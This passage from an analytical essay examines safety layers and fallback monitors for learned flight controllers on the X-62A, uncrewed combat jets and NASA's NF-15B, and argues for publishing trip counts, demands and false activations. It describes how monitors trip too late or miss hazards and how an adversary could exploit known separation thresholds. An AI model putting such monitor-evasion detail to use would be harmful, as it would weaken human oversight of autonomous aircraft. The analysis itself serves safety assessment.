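| Separation rule | Midair collision | Opponents who come closer than the rule allows |
| Gradual build-up | Meeting a hard condition unprepared | Sudden entry into an unfamiliar situation |
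| Simulated opponents and weapons | Collisions and stray missiles | Uncertain target positions, and the change in weight when a missile leaves |
| Known airspace | Stray traffic and people below | Unexpected aircraft and unfamiliar terrain |
| Chosen weather | Ice and poor visibility | Sensors and handling in cloud, ice or strong wind |
| Maintained sensors | Bad data reaching the controller | Wear, poor calibration and hurried repairs |

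The X-62A programmes haven't described weather or sensors, so the entries for these are based on the formation-flying plan and ordinary flight-test practice. A specialist team maintains the X-62A, which is one of a kind, so its sensors are probably in better condition than those of an aircraft operating from a remote airfield.

Bill Gray told The Air Current that every flight test was "low risk", which describes the combined effect of these measures. The better a team protects its flights, the less it can learn about the controller from the absence of accidents. In an invented example, the measures keep the chance of an accident over a whole campaign to 0.1% with a good controller and 0.5% with a poor one. The chance of a campaign without an accident is then 99.9% or 99.5%, so seeing one should multiply an observer's odds that the controller is good by 0.999/0.995, an increase of about 0.4%.

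### Gradual build-up and hard cases

The officials who ran the tests would reply that flight testing should work this way. Col. Valpiani told Air & Space Forces Magazine that live flights began only after simulations had shown the controllers to be routinely safe. The dogfights then progressed from defence to attack, and included engagements in which one aircraft started at a disadvantage. A team that works in stages can compare each step's results with its predictions and stop if they start to diverge. Starting with the hardest case would be reckless, even though it is the most informative.

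ACE skipped one planned step. Hefron said in DARPA's announcement that the X-62A let his team go straight to full scale without first flying a smaller aircraft, saving a year or more. The X-62A's safety trips and safety pilot made that a reasonable trade, but it means the gradual build-up relied on them too.

Officials also point out that dogfighting is a hard test. Valpiani called it "inherently very dangerous" and cited dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades. He described air combat as the most demanding "challenge case" for AI because it is so dynamic and fast. The argument is strong for aircraft control, because a controller that can manoeuvre near another jet at high speed and high g has shown precision it would rarely need while cruising.

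Different things may be hard for a pilot and for a neural network. Pilots lose sight of their opponents, tire, and have trouble thinking under high g. A network that receives its opponent's position as numbers has none of these problems. But a pilot may quickly recognise a frozen airspeed reading, while a network that was never trained on one might respond as if it were true. Dogfighting in good weather with working sensors is therefore hard in some ways and easy in others.

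Engineers also have a good reason to make some test conditions easy, because isolating one problem at a time makes failures easier to explain. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* compares such flights with laser weapon tests in which engineers program the target's path in advance, so that errors in the tracking mechanism don't confuse a test of the focusing mechanism. This approach leaves most combinations of conditions untried. If eight conditions can each be easy or hard, nine tests cover the all-easy case and each single hard condition, but there are 256 combinations. Most of them may be harmless, but the harmful ones could easily include a pair of hard conditions that each caused no trouble alone.

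### A change in the operational profile

The overall accident rate depends on how much of its time an aircraft spends in each kind of condition. If a fraction w of flying time is in hard conditions, then

**overall rate = (1 − w) × rate in easy conditions + w × rate in hard conditions**

The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any real aircraft. They are based on assumed accident rates of 10⁻⁵ per hour in easy conditions and 10⁻² per hour in hard ones.

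| Share of time in hard conditions | Overall accidents per hour | Average hours per accident | Chance of 100 hours without an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00001 | 100,000 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.00011 | 9,100 | 98.9% |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 330 | 74% |

Raising the share of hard conditions from 1% to 30% increases the accident rate about 27-fold, even with the same aircraft and software. Yet 100 test hours would probably pass without an accident under any of the three profiles. Even a team that repeated its 100 hours under the harsher profile would have a three in four chance of seeing no accident.

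At a 1% share, the 100 hours contain only one hour of hard conditions. The zero-failure bound on the accident rate in those conditions is then three per hour, which is too high to be useful. A team that pooled its results would report a bound of 0.03 per hour for the whole campaign. That bound would be correct for the test profile but could be up to 30 times too low for the new one.

Engineers could correct for a known change in flying conditions by estimating the accident rate in each condition separately and weighting the rates by the new shares of flight hours, provided they have enough hours in each condition. Showing that the rate in hard conditions is below 10⁻² per hour would take 300 accident-free hours of hard flying. That means 30,000 hours in total if only 1% of them are hard, or 1,000 if 30% are, which is a good reason to seek out hard cases such as dogfighting. The method can't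 correct for a condition that was never flown, because there is no data for estimating its rate.

### Where simulation and flight differed

Simulation can cover conditions that would be too dangerous to fly, and the X-62A's developers relied on it heavily. Before a Shield AI controller could fly, it was expected to destroy its opponent in more than 90% of simulated offensive matches and be destroyed in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. The company also scored controllers on smoothness, use of g-force and gun accuracy. Controllers then ran on real aircraft hardware on the ground before flight.

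Chris Graham, the Shield AI engineer who wrote the account, says one of the most significant lessons of the flights was that simulation and reality "do not match one-to-one". On early flights, pilots found that the controller closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and the engineers added it to the training. Graham reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

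A high kill rate in simulation would not have exposed this fault, and aggressive closing may even have helped the controller achieve one. The team found the fault because people in the cockpit disliked what the aircraft was doing. This is to the credit of the team's testing, but it also shows that the controller had passed the earlier stages with behaviour that worried experienced pilots. On an uncrewed jet, engineers would have to find the same problem in the data, and they would need to know to check closing speed.

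*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes such trouble in more detail, in a fixed-wing interceptor rather than a fighter. The first flights with the learned controller went badly, and the team couldn't tell whether the controller or the perception system was the cause. It therefore replaced the real target with a virtual one, whose position didn't depend on perception. In flight, the controller intercepted a stationary virtual target along paths similar to those in simulation, and the team concluded that the controller had transferred successfully from simulation.

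Those flights also put the controller in a situation it had not been trained for, because simulated engagements ended when the interceptor reached its target. In the air, the interceptor flew through the virtual target and kept going, and in three of six engagements the controller then made an aggressive manoeuvre to bring the target back into view. Near a real aircraft or the ground, an unplanned hard turn could be much more dangerous than a missed interception.

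The controller had also trained with 40 to 50 telemetry updates a second, but earlier flights had supplied only 10 to 20. An update could therefore be up to 100 milliseconds old, rather than at most 25. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second would travel 15 metres in the additional 75 milliseconds. Designers can include slow telemetry in a simulation only if they know that the real system will have it.

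The safety layer can also behave differently in flight than its model predicts, as with the load overshoots that Singletary and colleagues found with Guardrails. If a new condition makes both the learned controller and the safety layer's model less accurate, demands on the safety layer become more frequent just as the fallback becomes less reliable, so both d and p in the accident-rate equation rise.

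### Live sensors, exercises and missiles

Test conditions have become more realistic since 2022. The clearest step for a learned controller was HAVE HEAT, the April 2026 X-62A campaign of 27 intercepts against T-38 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes it as a move from simulated target data to live data from the jet's own sensor. An infrared sensor measures the direction to a warm target well but doesn't directly measure its distance, and cloud can hide the target. The controller therefore had to handle errors that a simulated target may not produce. A safety pilot was still on board, and neither Lockheed Martin nor New Atlas describes flights with a failing sensor.

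Testing did not move steadily from simulated opponents to real ones. In May 2024, after the live dogfights, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A while learned controllers responded to what the Air Force called a simulated threat, according to FlightGlobal. Shield AI describes the same flight as a dogfight scenario against a crewed F-16. Both descriptions may be accurate if a crewed F-16 played the threat.

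Uncrewed jets moved into military exercises in summer 2026, two years after Kendall's flight. Boeing's MQ-28 took part in Valiant Shield, which ran from 22 June to 1 July. AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* reports that it flew alongside F-35s, F-15EXs and support aircraft. In July an experimental Air Force unit flew the YFQ-44A from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The unit's commander said in MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* that the aim was to operate the jets "outside of a traditional test environment".

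Airmen at Creech practised servicing, refuelling, loading and relaunching the aircraft. This is useful evidence about maintenance, which can look easier than it is when a specialist test team does it. According to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026), the missiles they loaded were inert and the combat scenarios were simulated. The Air Force's operational test centre observed the exercise, and its commander said that data from such events could inform fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process". Getting realistic data earlier is good, but whether the Air Force should also make decisions earlier depends on how many hard conditions the exercises include.

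The two prototypes then fired real missiles. DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), a military news release from 15 July, reports that a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 at a digital target in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert. The team had first flown with inert missiles to check the aircraft's handling, then tested the data link to the weapon. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a similar shot from the YFQ-42A's internal weapons bay. These tests show that a missile can leave the aircraft safely and that operators' commands reach it. They add little evidence about autonomous flying near other aircraft, because a human decides whether to fire and a digital target doesn't manoeuvre into the path of another jet.

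*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes a November demonstration in which uncrewed jets flew in formation and carried out tactics beyond visual range under Shield AI's Hivemind software. Shield AI says it uses reinforcement learning "where appropriate", so part of the software may have been learned. It isn't established which part, if any, was learned or what could have overridden it.

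The largest step was due in December 2026 with Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida. La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026) describes plans for both types of uncrewed jet to fly with crewed fighters and go through a whole engagement, from finding a threat to attacking it with human authorisation. Two aircraft of each type had reached Florida by early December, according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*. In September, an officer in the experimental unit said it had not yet done a large-force exercise with them "for real". An exercise with many aircraft can produce traffic conflicts and confused tracks that a two-aircraft test can't, although it still takes place in airspace the organisers control.

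### The crash of a YFQ-42A

One of these programmes lost an aircraft on 6 April 2026, when a YFQ-42A crashed at about 1 p.m. after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was injured. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the same day, announced a pause in flight testing and called it premature to speculate about the cause. A company spokesman said that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended". That is fair as a statement about people on the ground, but the safeguards, whatever they were, did not prevent the loss of the aircraft.

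The Air Force told Defense One that it would follow its standard mishap procedures (*General Atomics pauses drone wingman flight tests after crash*). Ground testing continued during the pause. On 21 May, 45 days after the crash, General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) announced that the type was flying again. The company confirmed the aircraft was a total loss and traced the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Engineers changed the software, and technical authorities endorsed the changes after a joint review by the company and the Air Force.

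The company's wording could mean that the autopilot calculated the weight and centre of gravity wrongly, or that it had the right values and responded to them wrongly. Either mistake can bring down an aircraft. An aircraft that is 10% heavier than its software assumes needs about 5% more speed to produce enough lift. On a stable aircraft, the nose tends to return to its original angle after a disturbance, and the strength of this tendency is proportional to the distance between the centre of gravity and a point further back, called the neutral point. If that distance is half what the software assumes, a given movement of the elevator changes the nose angle about twice as much, and an autopilot tuned for the smaller response may overcorrect. Shortly after take-off, the aircraft has little height in which to recover. General Atomics hasn't published the size or direction of the error, so these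 examples may not match what happened on 6 April.

No public evidence shows that a learned component caused the crash. Calculating weight and balance is ordinary engineering, and the company's statements don't mention mission autonomy software running at the time. Such software was also a separate addition to the aircraft. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) describes the Sidekick program sending commands to the YFQ-42A's flight control system.

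The crash is still relevant to runtime assurance because engineers would normally trust software like an autopilot to carry out a fallback. In the Caravan tests by Collins and Boeing, the same flight controller flew the aircraft whether the selector had chosen the neural network's route or the backup's, so a serious fault in that controller would have defeated both. An incorrect weight could also cause a monitor to mispredict escape paths. If an aircraft is 10% heavier than the monitor assumes, the lift that should produce a 4 g turn produces only about 3.6 g, and the tightest level turn becomes about 11% wider. An escape predicted to be safe by a narrow margin might then cross the limit.

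The word "trusted" described the autopilot's role more than its history. General Atomics' president told Aviation Week (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*) that the fault came from a new high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype. The X-62A's fallback, by contrast, was the F-16's own control system, which had been in service for decades. A conventional design is easier to inspect than a neural network, and General Atomics found a specific cause and repair within weeks. But a conventional design's reliability still has to be established through analysis, testing and use, and a new aircraft often needs a new autopilot.

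General Atomics had reported push-button take-offs and landings two months before the crash, but those successes had not exposed the fault, or at least had not led anyone to correct it. The fault may have entered with a later software change, or it may have appeared only with a particular load of fuel and equipment. If the load was responsible, the crash would be an example of conventional software failing under a changed operational profile. Weight and centre of gravity will vary more in service than in early tests because aircraft will carry different sensors and weapons. Firing an AIM-120, for example, removes about 350 pounds from the aircraft at once.

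### Flying without a pilot on board

The crash happened in a phase of flight that humans handled on the X-62A, rather than its learned controllers. In the formation-flying plan, the safety pilot also flies the aircraft between test points, watches for stray traffic and looks out for risks that no automatic layer guards against, such as staying too long in the lead aircraft's jet wash. On an uncrewed aircraft, software or a person on the ground has to do all of this.

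Air Force Materiel Command quotes Col. Maryann Karlen, commandant of the Test Pilot School, calling the X-62A "the bridge" to uncrewed combat aviation, and credits the jet with 30 years of demonstrated onboard safety protections. Developers can fairly easily apply what they learn about training and updating controllers to uncrewed aircraft. But they can't carry over the protections, because these consist of one aircraft's safety trips, its ordinary flight controls and a trained pilot. As Hobbs and colleagues describe them, the trips monitor only the aircraft's own state, such as its angle of attack, speed and load, so they wouldn't keep an uncrewed jet away from other aircraft.

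A safety pilot can prevent many accidents without the effect showing in a test campaign's accident count. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that demands on the automatic layer arise once in 100 hours, the layer fails on one demand in 100, and the pilot rescues the aircraft from 95% of those failures. The accident rate from these demands is then one in 200,000 hours. Without the pilot, it is one in 10,000 hours, or 20 times as high. With or without the pilot, a 100-hour test campaign would have at least a 99% chance of ending without such an accident. If the pilot had also been stopping engagements before they became demands, removing the pilot would increase the accident rate by more than 20 times.

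A remote operator can do some of the safety pilot's job, but has to notice problems through the aircraft's sensors and a radio link. If noticing, deciding and transmitting take two seconds, a jet at 200 metres per second covers 400 metres before it starts to respond. The Air Force's rule that a human must decide whether to release a weapon is workable partly because that decision can usually wait or default to not firing, but avoiding a collision can't wait and may have no safe default. If the link fails, the aircraft must also return to a runway on its own, whereas a test on the X-62A ends when the safety pilot takes the controls.

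Some things are easier without a pilot on board. The automatic fallback can maneuver harder without injuring anyone, and there is no pilot to switch it off out of annoyance at false trips. Over an empty range, a test team could also let a learned controller fly into trouble, past the point where a safety pilot on the X-62A would normally have taken over, to see whether the fallback recovers the aircraft.

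## Unpublished trip counts, and what fuller records look like

When a safety layer takes over from a learned controller, outsiders learn only what the programme publishes, which so far has mostly been milestones and totals. The Air Force gave the number of flights and changed lines of code behind the X-62A's dogfights, and Lockheed Martin gave over 100 test points for its missile-evasion campaign. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* reports 27 intercepts in eight flights for HAVE HEAT. A technical report with a small readership may contain a trip count, but the announcements and press coverage don't. They also omit the causes of trips, the number of false trips and how close the aircraft came to its limits.

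### What officials withhold, and why

Lt. Col. Hefron, who ran the dogfighting programme for DARPA, gave reporters one such figure in April 2024: pilots had taken control from the software zero times in the 21 missions before the dogfights. On the same call he declined to say who won the dogfights, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he cited classification. He did say that the AI "performed well", according to Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building*.

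Neither report of the call includes any further explanation from him of the classification, but there are reasonable arguments for it. Results against ordinary F-16s would help a rival air force judge how good American software is. Details of the safety layer could be even more useful to an enemy. If an enemy pilot knew that an uncrewed jet's safety layer took over at 1,000 feet of separation, the pilot could close to that distance and force the jet into a predictable escape turn. Publishing trip counts could also make testing less useful, because a team that expects headlines about them may avoid the difficult tests that cause trips, which are the ones it learns most from.

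This case is strong for results, thresholds and escape manoeuvres, but much weaker for totals. Developers have already published more revealing details about the X-62A. Shield AI gave the altitude and separation at which its engagements had to stop, and Singletary and colleagues published their filter's limits, escape turn and blending formula. An operational jet needn't share those test settings, but a trip count from a test campaign needn't apply to it either. If Hefron could safely say that pilots had taken over zero times, it is hard to see why the number of automatic trips would give away tactics.

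### How accurate statements mislead

In 2003 Col. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the programme for Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground-collision system, for the Air Force Research Laboratory. He told Air Combat Command that the study he received "did not have denominators and was not usable". Once he had the flying hours, he could see that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft did not come from combat. One of Auto GCAS's developers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that six earlier systems that warned F-16 pilots about the ground hadn't changed the accident rate per flight hour. Pilots' stories alone might not have revealed this failure, because some pilot could probably have described a timely warning from each system.

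The 27 intercepts also need to be reported with the number of attempts. If HAVE HEAT made 27 attempts, all successful, the controller's failure rate is below about 11% with 95% confidence, but if it made 40, the controller failed almost a third of the time. The published total is consistent with both, though nothing suggests that it made 40.

"Success" also needs a definition. Singletary and colleagues counted all 14 of their test points as successes, although the aircraft briefly exceeded its load limits in three of them. The paper plots the loads, so readers can disagree with that count, which they couldn't do if the only reported result were that the system "performed well".

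Selection is harder to notice. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* reports that only the top-performing configurations from simulation went on to fly in Have Remy. This is sensible engineering, but it means the flights show how the best candidates perform, not how well the training method works in general. Selecting which flights to announce weakens the evidence more. Suppose a developer tries a manoeuvre ten times and announces only a success. A controller that completes the manoeuvre 30% of the time has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, chance of succeeding at least once. For a controller that completes it 90% of the time, the chance is almost 100%. The announcement should therefore raise a reader's odds that the controller is the better of the two by only about 3%. If the developer had promised to make a single attempt and report it whatever happened, news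 of a success would have tripled those odds.

Trips are easy to leave out of an announcement because the aircraft usually recovers and lands undamaged. A crash is harder to omit, and General Atomics had to say something when its YFQ-42A crashed.

In the following invented example, four programmes each announce, truthfully, that a learned controller flew 100 test points in 25 hours without an accident.

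| Programme | Trips | Demands | Demands the safety layer missed | Estimated d per hour | 95% upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, both real | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 78% |
| B | 60, all real | 60 | 0 | 2.4 | 5% |
| C | 40, all false | 0 | 0 | Below 0.12 | None |
| D | 10, all real | 15 | 5, all harmless by luck | 0.6 | 58% |

Programme B has an alarming controller and the best-tested safety layer. Programme C's pilots would probably want to switch the safety layer off. Programme D had five chances of an accident and should stop flying until its team knows what caused them. An outsider who has read only the announcement can't tell which programme issued it.

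### The service record of Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS has been in service on F-16s since the autumn of 2014, and its supporters usually cite the number of pilots and aircraft it has saved. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) gives eight pilots and seven aircraft by 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft by November 2023. In December 2026, a Lockheed Martin executive said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

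Zero saves in those last three years would be odd. The system saved twelve aircraft in nine years, or about 1.3 a year, and at that rate it would have saved about four more by the end of 2026. If saves occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of none is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. The company was probably repeating an old total, though a steep fall in flying by equipped F-16s could also explain the unchanged total.

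None of these sources gives the saves alongside the hours flown with Auto GCAS, so it is hard to say whether 12 is a large number. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force lost 87 F-16s and 69 lives to ground collisions between 1979 and the system's entry into service. That is between two and three aircraft a year, about twice the rate of credited saves. The gap could mean that Auto GCAS missed some collisions, but the fleet may also have flown less, and F-16s with analogue flight controls still lacked the system in about 2020. The total is surprisingly high, however, compared with an earlier projection. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* cites a projection that Auto GCAS would save 11 F-16s and nine pilots over the fleet's remaining life, and the system passed both numbers within about nine years.

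The F-35 received the system in 2019. About a year later, Asia Times reported that 92% of the F-35As in the US Air Force and Air National Guard had software capable of running it, and that it had not yet saved one. The system had been in service so briefly that there may not yet have been an F-35 pilot about to hit the ground.

#### What counts as a save

Counting an event as a save means judging that the aircraft would have crashed without the system, and the published totals don't include a rule for making that judgment. Air Force Reserve Command describes a save from the Arizona Air National Guard in which the pilot, call sign "Ocho", pulled up himself after Auto GCAS had already begun its recovery. Whether he would have cleared the ground without the system depends on how many seconds later he would have pulled up.

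Such judgements are easier for Auto GCAS than for most safety layers because it acts only after the point at which a human pilot would normally have pulled up. A pilot who is still diving when it activates has probably lost consciousness or doesn't realise where the ground is. A monitor that acted ten seconds earlier would produce many more apparent saves, but most of those pilots would have been about to recover anyway.

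#### Crashes it did not prevent

A list of saves contains only successes, so it can't be used to estimate p. If the 12 saved aircraft were the only demands that ever arose, p would be below 22% with 95% confidence. A single unprevented crash would raise that limit to about 32%. The Air Force Research Laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. Officials were already using that figure before the system entered service, so it must have begun as a prediction, and the saves are far too few to confirm it.

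An outsider should be able to find the missing number, because the Air Force generally releases a report after an F-16 is destroyed. They could search those reports for ground collisions by equipped aircraft and then sort the collisions by cause. Auto GCAS is designed not to activate in some conditions, such as landing. The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list also keep it from activating when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at a very high angle of attack. A crash in one of those conditions counts toward u, the rate of accidents from uncovered hazards, while a crash in which the system was working but acted too late counts toward p.

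The best evidence about p probably comes from pre-service testing. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that test teams flew more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in 2010. If all of them cleared the ground by the intended margin, p was below 0.15% in the conditions flown. But the 2,000 figure is for recoveries flown, and some of them may have missed that margin.

#### False activations

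The designers ranked avoiding interference above preventing collisions, so they had to learn what pilots consider a nuisance. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* describes how they did this using a version of the recovery that the pilot triggers by hand.

The only available rate is informal. A former member of the Air Force's 422nd test squadron told Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, that the squadron's pilots had three nuisance "flyups" in 1,000 hours. He also mentioned a pull-up during a gunnery pass, which the squadron attributed to rising terrain. Because three events are a small sample, the true rate could be as high as eight per 1,000 hours. "Nuisance" is also broader than "false", since pilots use it for recoveries that come too early as well as for unnecessary ones.

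Even at this low rate, most trips are false. Suppose equipped F-16s flew 100,000 hours a year for nine years. At three per 1,000 hours, they would have had 2,700 nuisance activations, or 225 for each of the 12 aircraft saved. The system might still be worthwhile, because the pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre and a pull-up usually takes only a few seconds. But counting all 2,712 trips as averted crashes would enormously overstate the benefit.

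#### What carries over to a learned controller

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and it guards a human pilot. Its record does not show how often a neural network would dive at the ground, so d cannot be applied to a network. Pilots hit the ground because they pass out, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. A network does none of these, but it might fly a smooth descent using a wrong altitude.

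The evidence about the switch and the fallback carries over better. An F-16 in a steep dive needs the same roll and pull whether a pilot or a learned controller put it there, and Auto GCAS takes full control, so the primary controller can't resist the recovery as the pilot could with Guardrails. The evidence about the monitor carries over only while the monitor's information is accurate. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. A pilot losing consciousness doesn't affect either of these, but a bad GPS position could cause a learned controller that navigates by the same GPS to fail while the monitor is using that position too.

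### NASA's neural network on an F-15

NASA's NF-15B test programme from 2006 published limited information about its number of trips, but described in detail how its safety layer worked and where its neural network did badly. The NF-15B was a modified F-15 with canards, small control surfaces ahead of the wing. A human pilot flew it through an experimental control system, and a neural network added corrections to the roll, pitch and yaw commands. The network learned in flight, adjusting its weights whenever the aircraft didn't respond as it should. NASA wanted to know whether this would help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft, so engineers simulated damage by locking one side of the tail in place or by using the canards to make the aircraft less stable.

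If a monitor tripped, the aircraft went back to its conventional control laws. This automatic fallback steadied the aircraft, as on the X-62A, and the pilot steered both before and after the trip.

#### A monitor that tripped too late

*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, lists the limits beyond which the network disengaged. In the wider of two settings, these included −2 to 5 g, 15,000 to 35,000 feet, and −4 to 12 degrees of angle of attack. The engineers' main fear was a "hardover", in which the network suddenly commands a control surface to move as far as it can and stay there. The network ran on a single computer with no backup, so one fault might cause this.

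In simulation, the monitor failed the test. After a hardover in pitch, it tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft was already rotating so fast that the load peaked at about 10.5 g. After a hardover in roll, it never tripped, because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit even though the aircraft's response was unacceptable. A log that recorded only trips would have shown the first run as an apparent success and the second as uneventful.

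NASA therefore added a "floating limiter", which monitors the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It keeps a window around the current command, and the network can change its command at any speed inside that window. The window drifts slowly to follow the command, so the network can still make a large correction gradually. If the command moves quickly in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window, and the limiter slows it down and signals the network to stop learning. If the command stays at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the limiter disengages the network. A command beyond a fixed outer range disengages it immediately. With this limiter, the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

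The engineers then inserted hardovers at half-second intervals throughout simulated manoeuvres, so that a 20-second manoeuvre produced 40 runs. If a hardover would have put more than 80% of the design limit load on the structure, they did not fly that test condition unless further analysis cleared it. In a few simulated cases with severe damage, the limiter disengaged the network almost as soon as it was switched on. These early disengagements stopped when recorded inputs from a human pilot replaced the scripted ones.

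#### The disengagements in flight

Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the limiter caused no nuisance trips with normal piloting, but disengaged the network in "a few instances" with aggressive flying. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* attributes every safety disengagement to very aggressive pilot inputs. This gives the cause of the disengagements, but not their number or the hours flown. The handling results cite nine flights by flight number, but the programme made others, so an outsider cannot calculate even a rate per flight.

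The cause of the trips matters for p. The limiter responds to a fast, sustained command from the network, which a correctly working network may produce when the pilot maneuvers aggressively. If that is what happened, the trips were probably false, and the flights contained no real demand. Nobody seems to have published what the aircraft would have done if the network had stayed engaged.

The pilots tested the switch and the fallback separately. They disengaged the network during 3 g turns and rolls to see whether the aircraft would jerk, and it didn't. Structural loads mostly stayed below 70% of the design limit, with a few peaks of 84% on the ailerons. However, the evidence that the monitor would catch a hardover came from simulation.

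NASA's computers recorded more than its papers include. A log file stored the time of each mode change, and the monitor sent its warnings to the control room, so someone could presumably have counted the trips in an afternoon.

#### Results that a trip count would miss

NASA published the network's bad results as well as its good ones. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, found that switching the network on brought no consistent improvement when the tail surface was stuck. It made the aircraft prone to rolling oscillations as the pilot tried to correct them, though it generally helped in pitch. In one test, however, a pilot tracking a turning F-18 with his gunsight rated the pitch handling worse with the network on, at 6 rather than 2.5 on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable).

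Bosworth and Williams-Hayes also report that one pilot rated the stuck tail a 6 for reaching formation position when he first flew it and a 3 on a later flight, with the network off both times. His rating changed because he had learned to compensate by moving the stick diagonally. If NASA had tested the network only on the later flight and compared it with the earlier rating, it would have credited the network with an improvement that came from the pilot's learning.

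The network did better when the canards made the aircraft less stable. One measure of how far an aircraft is from instability is its phase margin, in degrees, and a larger margin is safer. Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that at one severe setting the network raised the margin from 17 to 46 degrees. But the network's weights didn't settle, and one reached its limit when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre that used progressively faster stick movements. The changing weights also reduced the stability margin at high frequencies. Bosworth warns that continued adaptation could eventually have set off vibrations in the structure.

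If aggressive flying caused all the safety disengagements, these problems caused none. A network can make an aircraft harder to fly, or slowly use up its margins, without pushing any command past the limiter. Publishing only an exact trip count would have left out most of what NASA's engineers learned.

### The smallest useful trip record

An outsider who wants to estimate d, p and s needs very little data if the programme defined its terms before flying. A demand should include dangerous situations that the monitor missed. A failure should mean that the aircraft left its outer bounds, whether or not any harm followed. The NF-15B's simulated 10.5 g would then count as a failure even though the monitor tripped.

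The table gives an invented record for one version of a controller.

| What the programme publishes | Example | What an outsider can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Hours under learned control | 200 | The denominator for each rate |
| Demands that arose by themselves, and failures | 12 demands, no failures | d is about 0.06 per hour; p is below 22% |
| Provoked demands, and failures | 300 demands, 1 failure | p is below 1.6% for that mix of demands |
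| False trips, and accidents the safety layer caused | 6 false trips, no accidents | False trips occur about once in 33 hours; s is below 0.015 per hour |
| Pilot takeovers, and whether a monitor covered the hazard | 4 takeovers, 1 for an uncovered hazard | Up to 3 further demands; a first clue to u |

If the provoked demands resemble the natural ones, d·p is below about one per 1,000 hours. If the outsider doesn't believe they do, the natural demands alone give an upper limit of about 13 per 1,000 hours. Publishing the two kinds of demand separately lets readers choose which limit to use. It also protects a team that tests hard, because readers won't mistake 300 provoked trips for 300 controller errors.

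The estimate of s would still be poor. Two hundred hours without an accident caused by the safety layer is a short record, and six harmless false trips don't show that the seventh will be harmless. A short description of each false trip would help more than the count, since a false trip at 20,000 feet in empty sky matters less than one in close formation.

Programs should be able to collect the data. The Auto GCAS requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list include recording data about every activation, and NASA's research computer was logging mode changes in 2006. Missed demands take extra work to identify because they don't appear in an activation log.

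A programme could release all five rows without revealing how its aircraft fight, because they contain no thresholds, manoeuvres, positions or dogfight results. It could also add causes in broad groups, such as ground, other aircraft, airspace boundary, structural load and bad data. Margins to limits would be valuable too, given what happened on the NF-15B, and a programme could publish them as a percentage of each limit without disclosing the limit.

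Some risk would remain, because a high rate of demands involving other aircraft would suggest that the controller tends to fly close to them, and a rival might want to know that. Delaying publication by a year or two would make this information less valuable, especially for test software that engineers replace every few weeks. The delay might not be enough for a system near operational use. In that case, an examiner with security clearance could check the full log and publish only the resulting limits on d, p and s.

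## Whether the evidence carries over to more capable controllers

A full trip record gives estimates of d, p and s for one version of a controller, which its developers may replace within weeks. Buyers of an uncrewed jet will also want to install better software later without repeating the whole test campaign. "Better" can mean that the new controller does the same job more skilfully, that it uses more of the aircraft's performance, or that it makes decisions people used to make. Evidence about a safety layer carries over fairly well in the first case and much less well in the other two.

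### A guarantee for every possible command

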